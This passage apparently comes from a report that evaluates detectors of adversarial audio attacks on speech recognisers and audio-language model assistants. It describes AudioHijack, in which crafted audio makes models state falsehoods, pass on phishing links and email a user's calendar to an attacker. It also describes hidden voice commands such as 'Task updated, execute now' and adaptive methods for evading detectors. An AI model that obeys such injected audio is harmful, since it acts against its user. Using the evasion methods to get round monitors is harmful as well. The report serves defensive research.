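Both distributions favour "o", so the transcript would probably be the same and a person reading it would notice nothing. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

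H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, 2 bits for four tokens, when all are equally likely.

DistriBlock computes six characteristics at every time step. Four describe a single distribution: its entropy and its highest, lowest and median probabilities. The other two measure how much the distribution changes by the next time step. One of these is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

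D = sum over all tokens of p(now) × log [p(now) / p(next)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between a recogniser's successive predictions is zero if they are identical. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a version that gives the same value whichever prediction comes first. Recognisers process overlapping stretches of sound, so their predictions for ordinary speech should change gradually, whereas a perturbation might make them jump.

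The detector then reduces each of the six characteristics to one number for the whole clip by taking its mean, median, minimum or maximum over time, which gives 24 scores. For example, a benign clip with entropies of 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 over four time steps would have a mean entropy of 0.375, while an attacked clip with 1.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.7 would have a mean of 1.55.

The simplest classifier fits a bell curve to one score across a batch of benign clips and flags any new clip whose score is improbable under that curve. For example, if the mean entropy of benign clips averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.15, a clip at 0.375 would be unremarkable, but one at 1.55 would be more than seven standard deviations too high. The detector would also flag a clip with improbably low entropy, which means the recogniser was unusually certain. Other versions take a majority vote among three to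 nine of these classifiers. The most elaborate is a small neural network trained on 80 benign clips and 80 of Carlini and Wagner's attacks.

The whole check added about 20 milliseconds per clip on a data-centre graphics card. But it needs the recogniser's probabilities, so an outside company that sees only transcripts could not run it.

### How well DistriBlock detects attacks

Pizarro and colleagues used the same seven recognisers on which they had retested two earlier detectors, noise flooding and temporal dependency. The table gives average AUC over the seven recognisers and includes the better of the two earlier detectors for comparison.

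| Attack and benign audio | Bell curve | Neural network | Better earlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, clean speech | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.953 |
| Carlini and Wagner, noisy speech | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0.948 |
| Masked, clean speech | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| White-box garbling, clean speech | 0.866 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Black-box garbling by trial and error, clean speech | 0.597 | 0.694 | 0.594 |
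| Removal of some frequencies, clean speech | 0.898 | 0.919 | 0.816 |

The bell-curve results use the median probability, averaged over time. Mean entropy worked about as well, but measures of change between time steps were weaker. Pizarro and colleagues were surprised that the median worked so well and could not explain why. One possible reason is that in a vocabulary of thousands, the median token should have a probability near zero, so even a slight rise means that some probability has spread across the whole vocabulary.

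With thresholds chosen to keep the false positive rate at or below 1 per cent, average accuracy on the targeted attacks was 91.6 per cent for the bell curve detector and 92.6 per cent for the neural network. This implies that they caught about 84 and 86 per cent of attacks, compared with about 76 per cent for temporal dependency and 71 per cent for noise flooding. That is a clear improvement, but even the neural network misses about one attack in seven, and the household would have a false alarm every three days.

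Accuracy also varied between recognisers, which the average does not show. The bell curve reached 98.0 per cent accuracy on an English recogniser without a language model (the component that favours likely sequences of words) and 81.3 per cent on one of the same design with a language model. On two of the seven recognisers, one of the earlier detectors did better than any version of DistriBlock.

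Background noise makes a recogniser uncertain even without an attack, which probably explains the lower AUC on noisy speech. Pizarro and colleagues note that Meyer and others had already used one of these measures, the average divergence between time steps, to monitor how well a recogniser performed in noise. A high score may therefore mean only that noise or an accent has made the recogniser uncertain.

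The bell curve was fitted only to benign audio, though the researchers used some of Carlini and Wagner's attacks to rank the 24 scores. The neural network is a better test of generalisation because the only attacks in its training data were Carlini and Wagner's. Its AUC of 0.988 on masked attacks is weaker evidence of a general property than it looks, because a masked attack starts by running Carlini and Wagner's method and then reshapes the perturbation to make it harder to hear.

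White-box garbling is less closely related, and the network's AUC for it fell to 0.498 on a German recogniser and 0.519 on an English one, no better than chance. The bell curve scored 0.779 and 0.750 on the same recognisers, so some of what the network learned was probably a fingerprint. However, the network did better than the bell curve on average on the two black-box attacks, so the evidence for a fingerprint is mixed.

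The results on garbling look worse once a working threshold is set. The researchers required each detector to catch at least half the attacks in a validation set. To do so, the bell curve flagged 49 per cent of benign clips and the network 15 per cent, which would give the household about 15 false alarms a day from the bell curve or four to five from the network. Since garbling matters less for hidden commands, a company could reasonably tune the detector for targeted attacks and accept that it would miss most garbled clips. An attacker who knows about DistriBlock can get past it, though the resulting audio is much noisier.

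### Testing the neighbourhood of a clip

Very small perturbations are fragile because they move a clip only just past the decision boundary, the edge of the region where the recogniser outputs the target phrase. Benign speech tends to lie further from any such boundary.

Zong and colleagues altered a clip along two directions and plotted the effect as a heat map. One direction was the gradient, along which small changes affect the recogniser's output fastest, and the other was a random direction at right angles to it. Small steps in either direction drastically changed the transcripts of targeted attacks but hardly changed benign transcripts.

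The detector alters each clip by taking one step forwards and one backwards in each of two directions. For each of the four altered clips, it records how much the transcript changed, measured as edits divided by length, and how much the loss changed. The loss measures how badly the recogniser's probabilities fit the original transcript. The detector flags a clip if these eight numbers differ too much from those of benign speech. It needs the recogniser's probabilities as well as its transcripts, and it is trained without any attacks.

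The team tested it on two open recognisers, with 150 clips of each kind.

| Clips | Flagged on DeepSpeech | Flagged on DeepSpeech2 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted attacks | 100% | 100% |
| Garbling in many small steps | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Garbling in a single step | 57.3% | 22.0% |
| Benign, transcribed correctly | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Benign, transcribed wrongly | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Benign, with added noise | 6.0% | 5.3% |

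Every attack here was new to the detector, so the result for targeted attacks is better evidence of a general property than a high score on familiar attacks. With 150 clips per recogniser, the result is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2 per cent. However, all the targeted clips came from one method, an improved version of Carlini and Wagner's. The detector relies on adversarial clips being fragile, and attackers who prepare a clip to survive echoes in a room make it less fragile. The researchers produced one clip that should evade the detector, though with more audible distortion.

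At the rates for correctly transcribed speech, the household would get a false alarm every one to three days. On DeepSpeech2 the detector flagged misheard commands six times as often as correctly transcribed ones. False alarms on misheard commands inconvenience the user little, because those commands need repeating anyway. The detector needs more computation than DistriBlock, since each check runs the recogniser five times and calculates the gradient.

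### Whisper and other current recognisers

Most of the recognisers in these tests are older than those developers now build on, such as OpenAI's Whisper. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other physical systems, lists the convolutional network, temporal dependency and MVP-Ears as ways to detect attacks on speech recognisers, and all three date from 2018 or 2019. Work on Whisper has often focused on something other than detection. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong, 2025) studied an attack that exploits the marker Whisper uses to end a transcript. Its suggested defence, removing high frequencies from the audio, might stop the attack but would not detect it.

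The closest work to a detector of adversarial commands for Whisper detects hallucinations, the fluent text that Whisper sometimes produces from audio containing no speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, examined the activity of the encoder, the part of the model that converts sound into an internal representation. They found that a weighted sum of the encoder's internal values can separate hallucinations from normal transcription. Most of the information that separates them is in a small share of the values, and deeper layers carry more of it. Adjusting the values cut the hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 72.6 to 14.1 per cent for the small version of Whisper.

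A detector of adversarial audio could examine the same activity, but it would need attack examples for training and could learn features specific to those attacks, as the convolutional network did. DistriBlock's bell curve would be easier to adapt, because Whisper also chooses each token from a probability distribution and fitting the curve requires only benign recordings. However, if Whisper assigns high probabilities to text it hallucinates from noise, it may do the same for an attacker's phrase, and a detector that relies on uncertainty would miss the attack.

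## Detectors for assistants built on audio-language models

Detectors that compare transcripts or use a recogniser's probabilities rely on each clip having one right answer, the words somebody said. An audio-language model's reply has no single right answer, and the model picks each token partly at random, so it may word two replies to the same recording quite differently. A changed reply is therefore weak evidence of an attack. The model's output probabilities are also harder to interpret, because uncertainty is normal when a question has many good answers.

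Audio-language models can receive both instructions and data as audio, so a recording that the user wants summarised may itself contain instructions. If a colleague in a recorded meeting says "send Anna the budget by Friday", the model should report that sentence without acting on it. A detector therefore should not raise an alarm every time a recording contains a command. It has to judge whether the model is following someone other than the user, which is sometimes legitimate, as when the user says "deal with whatever my brother wants in this voicemail".

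AudioHijack, the attack by Chen and colleagues, makes this harder because the recording doesn't need to contain a spoken command. It makes the model begin its reply with a sentence chosen by the attacker, such as "OK, download from" followed by a web address, and the model then continues as if it had agreed to a request. This works even on models that cannot follow spoken instructions. A detector that searches the sound for a second voice or mangled words would probably find neither.

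A model with access to tools can act on such a sentence, so an attack can do more harm. But tool calls are also a natural point for detection, since a program can hold one for a second or two while it checks whether the user asked for it.

### What AudioHijack achieved

Chen and colleagues presented AudioHijack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. Its average success rates were 79 to 96 per cent on user requests that the researchers had not used when preparing the audio. They tried to make each of 13 models give ten chosen replies, testing each reply with 100 such requests, for 13,000 trials in total. In these replies, the model claimed that it could hear nothing, refused to help, stated a falsehood, passed on a phishing link or changed its persona. On the three models that can use tools, the replies also triggered web searches, file downloads and a two-step theft in which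 the model read the user's calendar and emailed it to the attacker.

The two-step theft had the lowest average success rate, 79 per cent, mostly because Voxtral-Mini, an open model from Mistral AI, often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. The attack succeeded 59 per cent of the time on that model. The simpler attacks succeeded least often on SpeechGPT, at 15 to 42 per cent, while the average for the other twelve models was above 90 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SpeechGPT's vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves an attacker little room for fine adjustments.

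The attack also works when it fills only a small part of a recording. On Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, a 15-second attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time in a one-minute clip and 58 per cent in a ten-minute clip. Lengthening the attack to 30 seconds raised success back to 89 per cent. A detector that averages its score over a whole recording might miss so short a stretch. A detector that scores each 15-second stretch separately has 40 chances to raise a false alarm in a ten-minute file. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent per stretch and independent errors, it would flag about a third of benign ten-minute files.

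The attack needs white-box access to the target model or a closely related one, so the researchers prepared audio on open models from Microsoft and Mistral. They then sent it as files through the companies' APIs to their commercial voice agents. The table shows the share of clips that caused the intended behaviour.

| Intended behaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
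|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Change persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are higher than an attacker would get with untried clips, because the team sent only clips that had already worked on the open models, 50 for each behaviour. Voxtral Small has the same audio component as the open model but a different language model, which probably explains its lower rates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack transfers poorly between unrelated model families, so these results don't show that an attacker could hijack a closed model that has no related open model. None of these tests played the sound through a loudspeaker.

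### Asking the model to check its own reply

The simplest detector in the study needs no access to the model's internals. After Voxtral-Mini answers, it is given the user's instruction and its own reply, and must judge whether the reply reflects injected instructions rather than what the user wanted. If it says yes, the exchange is flagged. This self-check caught 28 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of benign exchanges. For the household that gives 30 commands a day, that is more than one false alarm daily.

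The self-check's detection rate varied widely between kinds of attack. It almost never flagged replies in which the model claimed to hear nothing or refused to help, because an assistant may say those things for innocent reasons. It did better when the reply was plainly malicious. If all six kinds were equally common in the test and the self-check caught none of those two, it caught about 42 per cent of the other four on average. An attacker who wants to send an email or unlock a door has to make the model give one of the replies that are easier to flag, so the self-check may be somewhat more useful against the worst attacks than its overall average suggests.

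The check would be easier to apply to tool calls than to conversation. An assistant can run the check before it sends an email, but in a live voice chat the user may already have heard a phishing link. The check also needs the user's request as text, so a spoken request would have to go through a speech recogniser first.

Chen and colleagues separately tested a prompt that warned the model about auditory prompt injection and showed it one benign and one hijacked exchange. The prompt is meant to help the model resist attacks and does not flag them. It lowered attack success by less than 7 percentage points for most behaviours, and by more for refusals and phishing links.

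### Hiding part of the audio

Another detector uses the fragility of adversarial audio, as the transcript-comparing detectors do, but it looks at output probabilities instead of words. The researchers adapted it from UniGuardian, which detects attacks in text. The program runs the model on the full audio, then again with some of the audio tokens masked so that the model cannot use them. If x is the distribution of probabilities over possible tokens in the first run and m the distribution in the second, the score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence taken in both directions:

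D = KL(x ∥ m) + KL(m ∥ x)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is choosing between two tokens, and that their probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10 for the full audio of both a benign clip and an attacked one. Masking some of the benign clip changes them to 0.85 and 0.15, which gives a score of about 0.02. Masking some of the attacked clip removes part of a finely tuned signal, so the probabilities change to 0.60 and 0.40 and the score is about 0.54. A threshold between the two scores would separate the clips.

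In the test, the scores for attacks and benign requests overlapped a good deal. AUC was between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on how much audio the program masked. The equal error rate, at which the detector misses the same share of attacks as it wrongly flags benign requests, was between 21 and 36 per cent. At the thresholds that give those rates, the household would get six to eleven false alarms a day. Masking less audio worked better. Chen and colleagues think the hijacked model is so confident in the attacker's sentence that removing tokens has little effect.

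### WaveGuard with a different score

The team also tested WaveGuard, whose audio alterations had distinguished targeted attacks on speech recognisers from normal audio almost perfectly. They used four of these alterations (quantization, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding) at the settings WaveGuard's designers recommend. All four had an AUC below 0.6 against AudioHijack, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

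The researchers changed WaveGuard's detection measure as well as the target. Because there were no fixed transcripts to compare, they replaced character error rate with the divergence between output probabilities. They offer two likely reasons for the poor result: their perturbations resemble room echo, which the distortions may fail to remove, and the probabilities may be too unstable to serve as a signal.

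If the perturbation survives the distortion, no method of comparing outputs will detect the attack. If the score is the problem, a better score might make the method work. Playing the distorted clips to the model and checking whether they still hijack it would show which explanation is right. Comparing tool calls might work better than comparing probabilities or prose, because a request to send an email either appears in the second run or doesn't. This would require a second run of the model for every request, and it would miss attacks that only change what the model says.

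The result shows that a company cannot expect a detector from a conventional assistant to be similarly accurate when attached to an audio-language model. It does not contradict WaveGuard's original figures, which are for speech recognisers and for perturbations added to the waveform.

### Watching where the model's attention goes

The most accurate detector in the study examines attention weights. To produce each token, an audio-language model gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes. The model does this in parallel in many units called heads, spread over dozens of layers. During a successful AudioHijack attack, weight shifts from the user's request to the audio file.

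For each head, the detector adds up the weight on the audio and subtracts the weight on the request:

deviation = weight on audio − weight on user's request

Each head's deviation is the attention it gives to the audio minus the attention it gives to the request. In a made-up example, a head that gives 0.02 to the audio and 0.05 to the request has a deviation of −0.03. Principal component analysis condenses the deviations of all the heads into a few numbers that preserve most of the variation, and a support vector machine classifies the result.

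Chen and colleagues report 98 per cent precision and 93 per cent recall for the detector. If the test had equal numbers of attacks and benign clips, the false positive rate was about 1.9 per cent, or one false alarm every two days for the household. Chen and colleagues do not state how many clips they used or how they divided them between training and testing, so the figures could be less certain than they look. It is also unclear how the detector would handle requests such as "transcribe this", which require the model to attend closely to the audio.

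The researchers then attacked their own detector by lowering AudioHijack's minimum average attention weight for the adversarial audio from 0.015 to 0.01. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector's recall fell to 69 per cent and its precision to 90 per cent.

The adapted version of an attack could succeed against users about four times as often as the original. If the original works 90 per cent of the time without a detector, it would succeed in about 6 per cent of attempts with one. The adapted version would work 80 per cent of the time without a detector, but the detector would miss 31 per cent of these attacks, so about 25 per cent of attempts would succeed.

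The fall in precision is odd, because an attacker cannot change how a fixed detector scores benign audio. If the false positive rate had stayed at 1.9 per cent, precision would have been about 97 per cent. The team probably trained a new classifier on the adapted attacks or used a different mix of clips. If they retrained it, the 69 per cent detection rate applies to a defender who already has examples of the new attack, and a detector trained only on the original version might catch fewer. The attacker also changed only one setting, so this is a mild test of adaptive attacks.

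### Separating the voices

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) presents a detector for a different attack on the same kind of assistant. An attacker with only black-box access plays a command while the user is talking, so that the model receives both at once. The ten versions of the attack include ultrasound, speech distorted to resemble noise, and ordinary speech in a dialect or foreign language, which is hidden only from people who do not understand it. Many of the commands begin with a phrase such as "Task updated, execute now", which encourages the model to treat the second voice as a newer request.

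The attacks succeeded 49 per cent of the time on average across 11 models. They succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 69 per cent, and least often against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 27 per cent. Flash-Lite's low rate is weak evidence that it is safer, because it carried out only 42 per cent of ordinary requests without an attack, compared with 93 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

The team's detector, CADV, does not need a stored sample of the user's voice. It works in three steps, and blocks the input only if all three find something suspicious:

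1. A neural network splits the recording into a main track, which should be the user, and a secondary track. The secondary track has to be loud enough, relative to the main one, to matter.
2. A second network condenses each track into a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice. The detector compares the two lists, using a threshold that varies with the loudness of the secondary track. A low similarity suggests two different people.
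3. A speech recogniser transcribes the secondary track. The detector ignores it if the text is very short or consists of sounds such as laughter.

The table gives attack success, averaged over the 11 models, for five of the ten versions.

| Attack | Without CADV | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Very high frequency sound | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Speech broken into pulses | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| DolphinAttack | 81.6% | 34.0% |
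| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |

Across all ten versions, the average attack success rate fell from 49 to 14 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a maximum detection accuracy of 96 per cent. It also describes CADV as especially good at detecting DolphinAttack, which is hard to reconcile with the table, because if CADV had blocked four in five of those attacks, at most 20 per cent could have succeeded.

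False alarms depended heavily on background noise. Liu and colleagues mixed benign requests with background recordings from six places, 200 requests for each. CADV flagged none at a public station and no more than 1.5 per cent in traffic, on a bus or in a park. It flagged 14 per cent in a cafeteria and 35 per cent in a small meeting room with several people talking. At that last rate, someone who gave 30 commands a day would have about ten blocked. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask "Did you ask me to execute...?" in such cases, but they accept that the question is a burden.

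The rate was high in the meeting room because CADV is designed to detect a second person saying a complete sentence. It suits a phone that one person is talking to, but it would be a poor filter for a recorded meeting or a podcast with two hosts, where several voices are normal. It would probably also miss AudioHijack, because that attack doesn't hide a second speaker in the recording. Liu and colleagues say replays and clones of the user's own voice are also weak points, and they leave tests against attackers who use them to future work.

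They also tried attacks on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with 20 volunteers from their laboratory. The volunteers asked for the weather and a travel route while the equipment played the injected command. The inaudible attacks worked about 60 per cent of the time, and few volunteers noticed anything. In one demonstration, an injected command made the phone share the user's live location by text message.

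### Harmful requests are a separate problem

Developers of language models often add a guard model, a second model that classifies the first model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard is a well-known example for text. *AudioGuard* (2026) extends the idea to sound, and its subtitle describes it as "comprehensive audio safety protection across diverse threat models". It cites Llama Guard and AdvWave, an attack that jailbreaks audio-language models into giving answers they should refuse to give, such as instructions for violence.

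A guard model that looks for harmful content can do well on jailbreaks and still miss hidden commands, because their wording can be harmless. An assistant should act on "Email my calendar for the next three days to this address" if the user said it, but not if it came from a song. Telling these cases apart requires information about who gave the instruction, which the words don't contain.

The two problems involve some of the same techniques. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2026), Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues added a faint signal to a recording of someone asking about the weather, and five open audio-language models responded with harmful text in 60 to 78 per cent of attempts on average. Llama Guard, one of three measures of whether the attack succeeded, classed about 81 per cent of the replies on one set of harmful topics as unsafe, and 75 per cent on another. It would presumably have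 blocked those replies if it had been placed between the model and the user. It would not be expected to block AudioHijack's calendar email, which contains nothing it is designed to flag.

The right response to an alarm also depends on the type of attack. Asking "Did you want me to send this?" is a sensible safeguard against a hidden command, but a user attempting a jailbreak will say yes. Detection rates for harmful requests therefore do not show how well an assistant resists hidden commands, even when both attacks arrive as sound.

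### What the makers say

Microsoft responded to AudioHijack in a statement to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted by the news site Futurism. The company thanked the researchers and said that the study tested the model through "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that developers often build models into larger applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding further layers of protection. Mistral did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

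Microsoft's first point is fair, because Chen and colleagues called the models directly, defined the available tools themselves, and acknowledge that they did not test complete products or devices. An application that asks for confirmation before sending an email would have blocked some of the attacks, as Voxtral-Mini's questions did. But Microsoft names no detector and gives no detection rate in its statement, and it leaves much of the work to the developers who build on the model. Developers who use a model through a company's interface usually cannot read its attention weights, which the best detector in the study needs, so only the company or someone running an open copy could use that detector.

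Meng Chen, the lead author, told IEEE Spectrum that preparing an attack takes about half an hour. Chen also said that "single-point defenses" are difficult to make effective because the models have great difficulty distinguishing a user's intent from an attacker's. Liu and colleagues reported their attacks to the teams behind Alibaba's Qwen models and Doubao, but do not claim that either team has confirmed or fixed the problem.

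## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows how it works

Most of the detection figures so far come from attacks whose makers knew nothing about the detector. Real attackers may know a lot about it, because researchers publish their methods and often their code. Suppose a detector flags 97 per cent of attacks and an attacker has a copy of it. The attacker can make 100 clips, run them through the copy and use only the three or so that pass. If those clips behave the same way on the victim's device, the detector stops none of them.

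An attacker can also design clips to evade a detector. The AudioHijack team changed just one setting of their attack to get past their own attention-based detector. Other teams have adapted their attacks more extensively, and several detectors with near-perfect scores then did no better than guessing.

### What makes an attack adaptive

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the detector works and designs the audio to evade it. The attacker may have partial knowledge, such as the general method, or complete knowledge, including the detector's settings and threshold and the speech recogniser's parameters. Researchers usually test against an attacker with complete knowledge, since a detector that works against that attacker should also work against one who knows less.

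Many white-box tests do not meet this definition because the attacker knows the recogniser's internals but ignores the detector. Carlini and Wagner's attack is an example. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this attacker a static adversary in *FraudWhistler*, which presents a detector for speaker recognition. Such an attacker can rebuild the recognition model exactly but treats it as unprotected.

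Making an attack louder does not make it adaptive. Hussain and colleagues tested attacks built for an unprotected recogniser on one protected by WaveGuard, their detector that compares transcripts. The attacks did not transfer, even with large perturbations.

An adaptive attack is designed to fool a particular detector, so an attack can be new to a detector without being adaptive. The network that Samizade's team trained on black-box attacks did no better than chance on white-box ones, although nobody had designed those to fool it. A detector that passes a test on unfamiliar attacks has learned a property that existing attacks share, but an adaptive attacker looks for audio that lacks it.

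### How the test works

Let x be the original recording, d the perturbation, C the recogniser, s the detector's score and t its threshold. The attacker sets a limit on how far d may change any sample, which keeps it fairly quiet, and looks for a d that meets two conditions:

C(x + d) = the attacker's command

s(x + d) ≤ t

An ordinary attack has to meet only the first. To search for a d that meets both, the tester's program combines them into one quantity that it can lower gradually:

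total = error(x + d) + w × s(x + d)

The error measures how far the recogniser is from outputting the command, and w sets how much evading the detector counts towards the total. The program uses the gradient to find the direction in which small changes to the samples lower the total fastest. It changes the samples slightly in that direction and repeats the process, often thousands of times.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector raises an alarm when a recording scores above 0.4. An ordinary attack gets the assistant to recognize the command by changing samples by up to 80 units, but it scores 0.9 and triggers the alarm. An adaptive attack scores 0.3 and avoids the alarm, but has to change samples by up to 200 units. A tester who limited changes to 150 units would call the detector secure, but would call it broken if the limit were 300. A careful tester therefore raises the limit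 in stages and records where the detector fails.

Detectors that look for fragile transcripts or unstable probabilities are especially vulnerable to an attacker who knows how they work, because the attacker can make a clip more stable by adding slightly more noise to it.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks to evade an image detector that adds random noise to a picture and raises an alarm if the classifier's internal scores change too much. Its designers had reported that it caught 71.4 per cent of attacks. Tramèr's team made attack images whose scores imitated those of an ordinary picture, and detection fell to 17 per cent. When they also made the images stable under noise, the detector caught none, although it still raised some false alarms on ordinary pictures.

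### Detectors without a usable gradient

Some detectors include a step, such as rounding, that gives the attacker's program no indication of how to change the audio. If a detector rounds samples to the nearest multiple of 1,024, then 1,000 and 1,001 both become 1,024. A change that small doesn't affect the result, so the gradient is zero and the program stops making progress. The designers may then conclude that the detector is robust when only their search method has failed.

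If a detector includes a step that makes its gradient useless, an attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation while calculating the gradient, then use the real step to check the result. The attacker can also do without the gradient by trying many small random changes and keeping those that help. Tramèr's team used random changes to attack an image classifier whose designers had deliberately built in sudden jumps to make gradients useless. The designers had reported that their best version classified 50.0 per cent of attacked images correctly. Under the new attack, it classified 0.16 per cent correctly.

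An attack that approximates the gradient poorly can make a detector look stronger than it is. For two of WaveGuard's alterations, rounding and filtering, Hussain and colleagues calculated the gradient as if the alteration did nothing, and the attack succeeded. The same shortcut failed against the two alterations that rebuild the sound from a description of the speech, so they wrote smooth versions of both. If they had used only the shortcut, those two alterations would have appeared to resist even very loud attacks.

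### WaveGuard against an informed attacker

Hussain's team gave their attacker complete knowledge of WaveGuard and used the same 100 recordings as in their main test, with DeepSpeech as the recogniser. The attacker's clip had to produce the command both before and after WaveGuard altered it, so that the two transcripts matched. At first the attacker could change each sample by up to 500 units, five times the largest change that Carlini and Wagner's attack makes. They raised the limit to 1,000 and then 4,000 for the alterations that the attacker had not defeated.

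The table shows how much quieter the perturbation's peak was than the speech's peak, the share of clips that produced the exact command, and how well the detector performed.

| Alteration and limit | Perturbation below speech | Exact command before alteration | Exact command after alteration | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, 500 | 45.3 dB | 100% | – | – | – |
| Filtering, 500 | 44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 | 50.0% |
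| Quantization, 500 | 36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 | 50.0% |
| Downsampling, 500 | 32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 | 50.0% |
| Mel spectrogram, 500 | 29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 | 95.5% |
| Linear predictive coding, 500 | 29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 | 86.0% |
| Mel spectrogram, 1,000 | 23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 0.92 | 84.0% |
| Linear predictive coding, 1,000 | 23.5 dB | 72% | 0% | 0.77 | 72.5% |
| Mel spectrogram, 4,000 | 15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 | 50.0% |
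| Linear predictive coding, 4,000 | 16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 | 50.0% |

Detectors based on filtering, quantization and downsampling each had an AUC of at least 0.99 against Carlini and Wagner's original attack, but they did no better than chance against an attacker who knew how they worked. The attacker needed about one decibel of extra noise to evade the filtering detector.

An AUC of 0.11 means that an attack scores higher than a benign clip only 11 per cent of the time. This happens because the attacks' transcripts have become more stable than those of ordinary speech. A defender could reverse the rule and flag clips with unusually stable transcripts, which would raise the AUC to 0.89. But an attacker who knew this could stop optimising earlier, so that the transcripts differ about as much as those of ordinary speech.

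The mel spectrogram and linear predictive coding defenses still worked at the first perturbation limit. To evade them completely, the attacker needed a perturbation roughly 30 times the amplitude of one that fools an unprotected DeepSpeech. These are the best results under adaptive attack for any detector that compares transcripts, plausibly because the perturbation has to survive when the audio is reduced to a summary of the speech sounds.

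WaveGuard may fail at lower noise levels than the table suggests. At the first limit, most of the clips aimed at these two alterations did not produce the exact command even before the alteration, so the high AUC partly reflects attacks that had already failed. The program also reduced the noise only after both transcripts matched the command exactly, but WaveGuard accepts a clip if the transcripts are similar. An attacker who aimed for similar transcripts might need less noise.

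The team favoured the attacker by revealing exactly which random noise the detector would use in linear predictive coding. If the detector used fresh noise for every clip, the attacker would have to prepare for many possibilities. That would probably help the detector somewhat, but Tramèr's team found that randomness rarely adds much unless designers have a principled reason for it.

### When people can hear the attack

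Hussain's team argue that WaveGuard's two best alterations are a strong defence because an attacker can get past them only with noise that people can hear. This is a fair argument when the owner is present in a quiet room, where the perturbation that defeated the mel spectrogram would be about 16 decibels louder than the background noise. An owner who hears a burst of hiss and then hears the assistant confirm a purchase can cancel it.

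The argument assumes that somebody is listening. An attacker who wants a door unlocked has good reason to wait until the house is empty, when the clip could play through a loudspeaker left on indoors. People also give recordings to audio-language models so that they don't have to listen to them. Someone who asks for a summary of an hour-long meeting will not notice three noisy seconds in the middle, and an automated agent that fetches audio files has no listener at all. The AudioHijack tests showed that WaveGuard does not transfer well to these models, but the same objection applies to any detector that fails only against loud attacks.

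The argument is weaker for music, even when people are in the room. Hussain's team used recordings of speech, which contain pauses where noise stands out. A song has fewer pauses, and its drums and cymbals already sound like noise. CommanderSong showed that an attacker can hide commands in songs, but its attack did not also have to evade a detector.

The loudness figure is also only a rough guide to what people notice. In tests by Pizarro and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were on average 43 decibels quieter than the speech and the masked attack's were only 35 decibels quieter, yet the masked attack is harder to hear. An attacker could try to mask the noise needed to evade WaveGuard in the same way, and a limit on the size of the perturbation would not show that the noise had become harder to hear.

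Noise that people can hear may still carry a hidden command. In the 2016 experiments on mangled speech, listeners heard the white-box commands but almost never understood them. Many people would blame a hiss on a bad connection or a cheap loudspeaker.

Forcing the attacker to be loud helps protect a phone in somebody's hand or a smart speaker in an occupied room, but it does little when the audio is an uploaded file or nobody is home.

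### The two tests of temporal dependency

The temporal-dependency test transcribes the start of a clip separately and compares the result with the start of the full clip's transcript. This detector passed its designers' adaptive evaluation but later failed a better one.

Yang and colleagues considered their detector hard to attack because the comparison it makes cannot be differentiated, but they still tried three adaptive attacks. One altered only the first part of the recording and succeeded 2 per cent of the time. Another attacked the two parts separately and joined them, but the joined clip no longer gave the command. The third tried to produce the intended transcript from the whole clip and from its first part at the same time.

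The third attack reduced the AUC to 0.607 when the attacker and the detector both used the first half of the clip, compared with about 0.93 for ordinary attacks. When the attacker prepared for one half but the detector used two-thirds, the AUC was 0.957. Yang's team therefore suggested choosing the portion at random for each clip, between 20 and 80 per cent. Against an attacker who had prepared for three different portions, the random version had an AUC of 0.785. The team described this version as robust and concluded that temporal dependency resists adaptive attacks.

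Tramèr and colleagues doubted this because Yang's attack sometimes failed even though Yang's team had put no limit on the noise. An attacker with no limit should always succeed, if only by drowning out the original recording, so a failure suggests a fault in the attack program. Tramèr's team suspected that Yang's program gave the attack's two goals the same weight when each needed its own, or that the complicated code it built on had caused problems. They couldn't check because Yang's team had not published the attack code.

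They then wrote their own version of the third attack and kept a single weight. Every clip produced the attacker's command and fooled the detector, including the version of the detector that picks portions at random, so using a single weight was not the problem. The median perturbation changed samples by up to 46 units, about one decibel louder than the 41 units for an unprotected recogniser.

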